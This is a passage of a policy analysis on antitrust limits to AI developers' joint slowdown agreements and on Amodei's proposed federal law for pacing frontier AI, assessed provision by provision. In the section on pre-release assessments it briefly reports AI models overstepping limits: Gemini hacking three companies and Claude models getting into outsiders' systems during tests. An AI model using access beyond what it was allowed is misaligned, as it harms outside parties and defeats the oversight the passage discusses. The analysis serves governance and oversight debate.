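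An agreement to slow down generally would be harder to defend under competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their other cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid.

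Companies therefore have a better chance in Europe than in the United States of arguing that safety outweighs a loss of competition. But a joint limit on capability growth would have to be indispensable, which is hard to show when a legislature could impose one. If all the leading developers joined, the agreement could also fail the requirement to leave enough competition in the market.

### Ways to allow useful cooperation

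In October the Trump administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that even a limited waiver could strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

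The simplest option is for the antitrust agencies to explain what they will allow, without giving any exemption. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than one would think from the argument over a waiver. Guidance is quick and does not weaken the law for anyone else. But a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind the courts or private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

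Government supervision would make talks between developers harder to abuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but still want properly structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Officials could set the agenda, attend every meeting and publish minutes with the security details removed. Informal approval gives no immunity, so the companies would also need a basis in law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 may offer one. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that officials supervise, if the Attorney General finds that the purpose can't be achieved in a less anticompetitive way. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. But the Act was designed mainly to increase supplies, so using it to slow an industry down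 would stretch its purpose, and the current administration does not want a slowdown.

Congress could instead write a safe harbour, a provision that protects specified conduct from lawsuits. It could cover incident data and common tests, exclude prices and release dates, be open to any developer, and expire after two years. This would give companies certainty that guidance can't. But they might lobby to widen the list of protected subjects, and if it included limits on capability growth, a few companies could decide how fast everyone's AI improves.

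A law that slows every covered developer, such as one imposing a waiting period, would make a private agreement unnecessary. It would bind developers that refused to cooperate, and voters could remove the legislators who passed it, which answers much of Karpf's objection. Companies could safely lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has held since a 1961 case about railroads and truckers that the Sherman Act generally does not punish joint lobbying, even for a law that would hurt competitors. That protection makes joint lobbying attractive to companies that want to keep rivals out, so legislators would have to examine the companies' drafts closely.

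The best way to permit an agreement depends on what it covers. For incident data and common tests, agency guidance is probably enough at first, with a narrow safe harbour if fear of lawsuits still keeps companies from talking. It is better for a regulator to set common thresholds, after hearing from both small and large developers. Only legislation should limit capability growth. The Supreme Court told the engineers to take their argument about dangerous competition to Congress, which is still good advice for AI developers, even if Congress acts more slowly than they would like.

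## A complete proposal assessed, provision by provision

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an outline for a federal law that would slow AI development, so that the pace would not depend on a private agreement. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest in such laws once Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. His five principles would bind only companies at or near the frontier (HotAir, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026; Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

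1. A developer must assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It must publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, must test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks. If a risk is unacceptable, the government may block release, training or internal use through a defined administrative process.
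3. Every frontier developer must admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A developer must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency must set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and block the training or use of models that cross a threshold without meeting them.

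The federal rules would mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that obeyed them could still be sued for negligence. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China.

| Provision | Hazard | Evidence | Cost to a newcomer at the frontier | Could it protect a lead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Misuse and loss of control, including inside the company | Strong: serious incidents have happened before release | Low, mostly staff time | Hardly |
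| Testing and blocking | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Strong for cyberattacks, weaker for biology | High if it has to queue | Yes, if decisions are slow or the standard is secret |
| Embedded evaluators | Unsafe practices inside the company | Good reasons, but a short record | Mostly fixed | A little |
| Waiting period | AI building its successors without human involvement | Partly forecasts | Low, since it can keep selling | Yes, if followers must wait as long |
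| Safety thresholds | Capability growing faster than safeguards | No agreed measure yet | Unknown until someone writes the requirements | Yes, if they copy the leader's methods |

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The market effect of all five provisions depends on which developers count as "at or near the frontier". HotAir reproduces a criticism that a sample bill from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about 1 percent of what real frontier models use. The 1 percent figure looks too low for many models, since Kaplan disclosed four days after the essay that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

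A training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs on its own would cover companies far from the frontier. Anthropic's June framework avoided this by also setting minimums for AI revenue or research spending. A bill without those minimums would deserve criticism for covering such companies.

### Assessments, tests and the power to block

Most existing laws focus on what a developer releases, but much of the recent trouble began before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Other incidents support it, though, because a rule that applied only at release would have come too late for them as well. According to LawAI's *How to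 Make an AI Deal With China*, Google revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May, and Anthropic disclosed four cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems during tests.

Assessing risks before training and internal use is therefore the best supported of the five provisions. It also adds little work, because a developer has to think through these risks anyway. But a careless company can still write a reassuring report. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta could not easily game. He adds that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy. Auditors with access to internal records could catch some false statements, though not an honest but inadequate plan.

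The power to block is more likely to affect competition. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), David Sacks in August called an earlier version of the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait to be tested while China moved ahead.

Whether a queue forms depends mostly on staffing. Suppose one government team needs three weeks to test a model, so it can test about 17 a year. If ten developers each submit two models a year, the backlog grows by about three models a year, and a new applicant at the end of the first year waits roughly two months for its test to begin. This backlog would hurt newcomers most, and a second team would remove it.

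Anthropic's own lobbying has been more cautious about blocking models than the outline is. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended it by explaining that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI complained that the draft allowed blocking only for imminent catastrophic harm. The November outline drops that limit. Court approval is still worth keeping in some form, because it would protect a start-up from an unexplained order like the one that shut down Fable 5.

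### Can embedded evaluators be independent?

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Under his September plan, evaluators could enter a developer's offices, see its systems and internal risk assessments, and publish their findings with limited redactions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

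Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that this leaves out the powers that make bank supervisors effective. Supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, whereas evaluators under the September plan could only investigate and report. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays the interview, also reports her view that evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if a company could pick them, choose what to show them and ignore them. The November outline partly addresses this, because an agency could block a model after reading the evaluators' findings.

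It does less to answer doubts about who the evaluators are. HotAir argues that the outside auditors are legally separate from Anthropic but not separate in practice, because they share funders, friendships and a history in the effective altruism movement. Much of the suspicion falls on METR, a non-profit evaluator. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's website said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI developers for its evaluations, though some had given it model access and computing credits. That policy addresses concerns about fees but not about shared donors or friendships.

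METR's published work doesn't settle whether it is independent either. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in embarrassed OpenAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That finding is alarming about Anthropic, but it also supports the law Amodei wants. A report that stopped Anthropic from making a major release would be much better evidence of independence. So far, critics have shown that ties could bias METR's judgement, but not that they have.

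Access is a more immediate problem. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. These assessments would start with how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what it permits them to do, and how well it has aligned its models. Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators would try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, which would make it harder for either side to avoid scrutiny by giving a vague verdict.

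Amodei would also accept government employees as evaluators. They would not need a developer's fees or goodwill, and they could share evidence directly with the agency that blocks models. But Hill points out that bank supervisors have missed major failures and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. Government evaluators also answer to an administration, and a start-up might not trust the one that secretly chose who could use GPT-5.6. A mixed team would be safer than either kind alone, provided each group could publish a dissent.

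Hill warns that constant supervision is expensive and can strengthen large companies. Like other fixed costs, this one should matter little if the law covers only large developers. A five-person team might cost $2 million a year, or 0.2 percent of a $1 billion research budget.

### What the waiting period does to a lead

The waiting period is meant to address full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each new model before it sped up the next one.

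Suppose the leading developer finishes a model on January 1, and a follower finishes an equally capable one on May 1. The effect on competition depends on what "significantly more capable" is measured against. Both companies have to wait if each model is compared with its own developer's previous model, but only the leader has to wait if the comparison is with every model already in use.

| Rule | Leader can use its model for AI research | Follower can use its model for AI research | Gap |
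| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wait | January 1 | May 1 | 4 months |
| 60 days for both | March 2 | June 30 | 4 months |
| 90 days for both | April 1 | July 30 | 4 months |
| 60 days for the leader only | March 2 | May 1 | 2 months |
| 90 days for the leader only | April 1 | May 1 | 1 month |

The gap therefore stays the same if all developers wait equally and narrows if only the leader waits. The leader's overall lead would shrink more slowly than the last two rows suggest, because it could keep doing research with its previous model. If research with that model ran at 80 percent of full pace, a 60-day wait would set the leader back 12 days and a 90-day wait 18 days. A four-month lead would shrink by 10 to 15 percent with each new model.

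The same effect limits the wait's safety benefit. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the wait in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new frontier model delayed superintelligence by about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

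Making both companies wait would be better for safety, because the follower's model is a different system that nobody has studied, even if it matches the leader's in skill. Competition is a reason to make only the leader wait. Lawmakers can't fully satisfy both concerns, and a much longer wait would make the choice harder. If an agency raised the wait to 180 days for the leader alone, the follower could start using its model two months before the leader did.

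The wait would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind. If American progress slipped by 126 days and theirs did not, a lead of six and a half months would fall to about two and a half. But the article predicts that Chinese progress would slow too, because Chinese developers learn from American work. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not. It concludes that limits on how American companies do research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. This seems a fair answer to the claim that any domestic slowdown would let China win the race, although it depends on how much Chinese developers gain from copying.

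### Thresholds that nobody can measure yet

For the last provision, Amodei would rather block individual models than cap computing power, and he names an AI safety body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a possible regulator, which could act before a danger was imminent. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objects that nobody could enforce the thresholds because the necessary capability measures are still in development. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* also quotes him as suspecting that American companies want barriers because cheaper Chinese models are beating them.

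The measurement objection applies more to general capability than to particular dangers, since AISI can already test whether a model takes over a simulated network. A threshold for that skill would be a hazard-specific rule, unlike a threshold on a general index.

A threshold can narrow the leading developer's lead, because a developer that reaches it without adequate safeguards has to stop while others catch up. It can also protect that lead if the agency writes the leading developer's own methods into the standard.

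OpenAI's proposals have the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June framework left thresholds, measurement methods and assessor organisations largely undefined. The framework was far more specific about preemption, under which federal law would override state law. The pretraining-loss measure that OpenAI has since suggested would not fill the gap, because it tracks general progress and regulators could not use it to identify dangerous models.

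The two companies differ mainly over state rules. Amodei wants states to be free to adopt stronger rules in most areas, which protects the public if Congress passes a weak law. But a start-up might find one strict federal rule easier to meet than a federal rule and a dozen state ones, so preemption could help small companies as well as large ones.

### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller internal experiments continued. Anthropic reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier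 models until it could detect misuse better.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. The developer probably lost less than that, because research continued during the delay.

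Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it also means the delay was not new in November. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Embedded evaluators with access to computing records could check both the delay and the 14-day wait, and Anthropic could invite them to publish the dates.

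### Criticism from both sides

Some critics think the plan would close the market. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules designed for companies with armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. His first objection is weaker if the law really exempts every developer behind the frontier. The second applies to any power to block AI systems, and the secret access lists of 2026 make it credible.

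Others think the plan is much too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by a total of 84 days if it is six generations of models away and all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is lower largely because they assume that research continues. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

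Lifland (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the outline in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. No American lead is that long, so he wants the United States to pause and then seek a deal with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

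Sanders and Casar's bill goes further still, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development. The ban would not protect any company's lead in superintelligence, because nobody would be allowed to build it. The pause could protect today's leaders by letting them keep selling their best models without fear that a newcomer would surpass them, although followers might still catch up if the pause applied only above the current frontier.

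The case for the ban depends on whether regulators can recognise a dangerous model in time. Westover and Sheffield argue that judging models one by one is bound to fail, because scientists have no reliable way to determine what a model might do in future. If they are right, regulators using Amodei's tests and thresholds would approve dangerous models. But the same ignorance makes it hard to say which systems the ban should cover. A legislature that found the evidence too weak for a permanent ban could adopt a pause with an expiry date, and use the time to develop the tests that Amodei's plan requires.

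### Amendments

Each provision could keep most of its safety effect with less effect on the market.

| Provision | Amendment | Effect on competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | One public template, which states accept as part of their own filings | Newcomers avoid duplicate paperwork |
| Testing and blocking | Published standards, a 30-day deadline that only a judge can extend, and a levy on revenue to pay for testing | Newcomers know what to prepare for and how long it will take |
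| Embedded evaluators | The regulator assigns and rotates them, and bars them from joining a rival for a year | No developer can choose a friendly evaluator or learn a rival's secrets |
| Waiting period | A full wait for the first model at a new capability level, and a shorter one for later models that pass the same checks | Followers catch up a little |
| Safety thresholds | Requirements based on named dangers and on results, with a review every two years | Developers can use their own methods |

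The amendment to the waiting period needs the most care. If evaluators use the leader's 60-day wait to work out which checks matter, they could then examine the follower's model in 30 days. The follower would finish on May 1 and start using its model on May 31, and the gap would fall from 120 days to 90. Evaluators would still examine every new model, and the regulator could restore the full 60 days if a model behaved unexpectedly. The wait should also cover research that uses another company's model. Otherwise a rival could buy access to the leader's new model and use it to build a successor before the leader was allowed to.

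The provisions should also differ in which developers they cover. The requirements for embedded evaluators and full risk assessments should apply only to developers above the revenue or spending minimums in Anthropic's June framework, but the power to block a dangerous model should apply regardless of a developer's revenue or spending.
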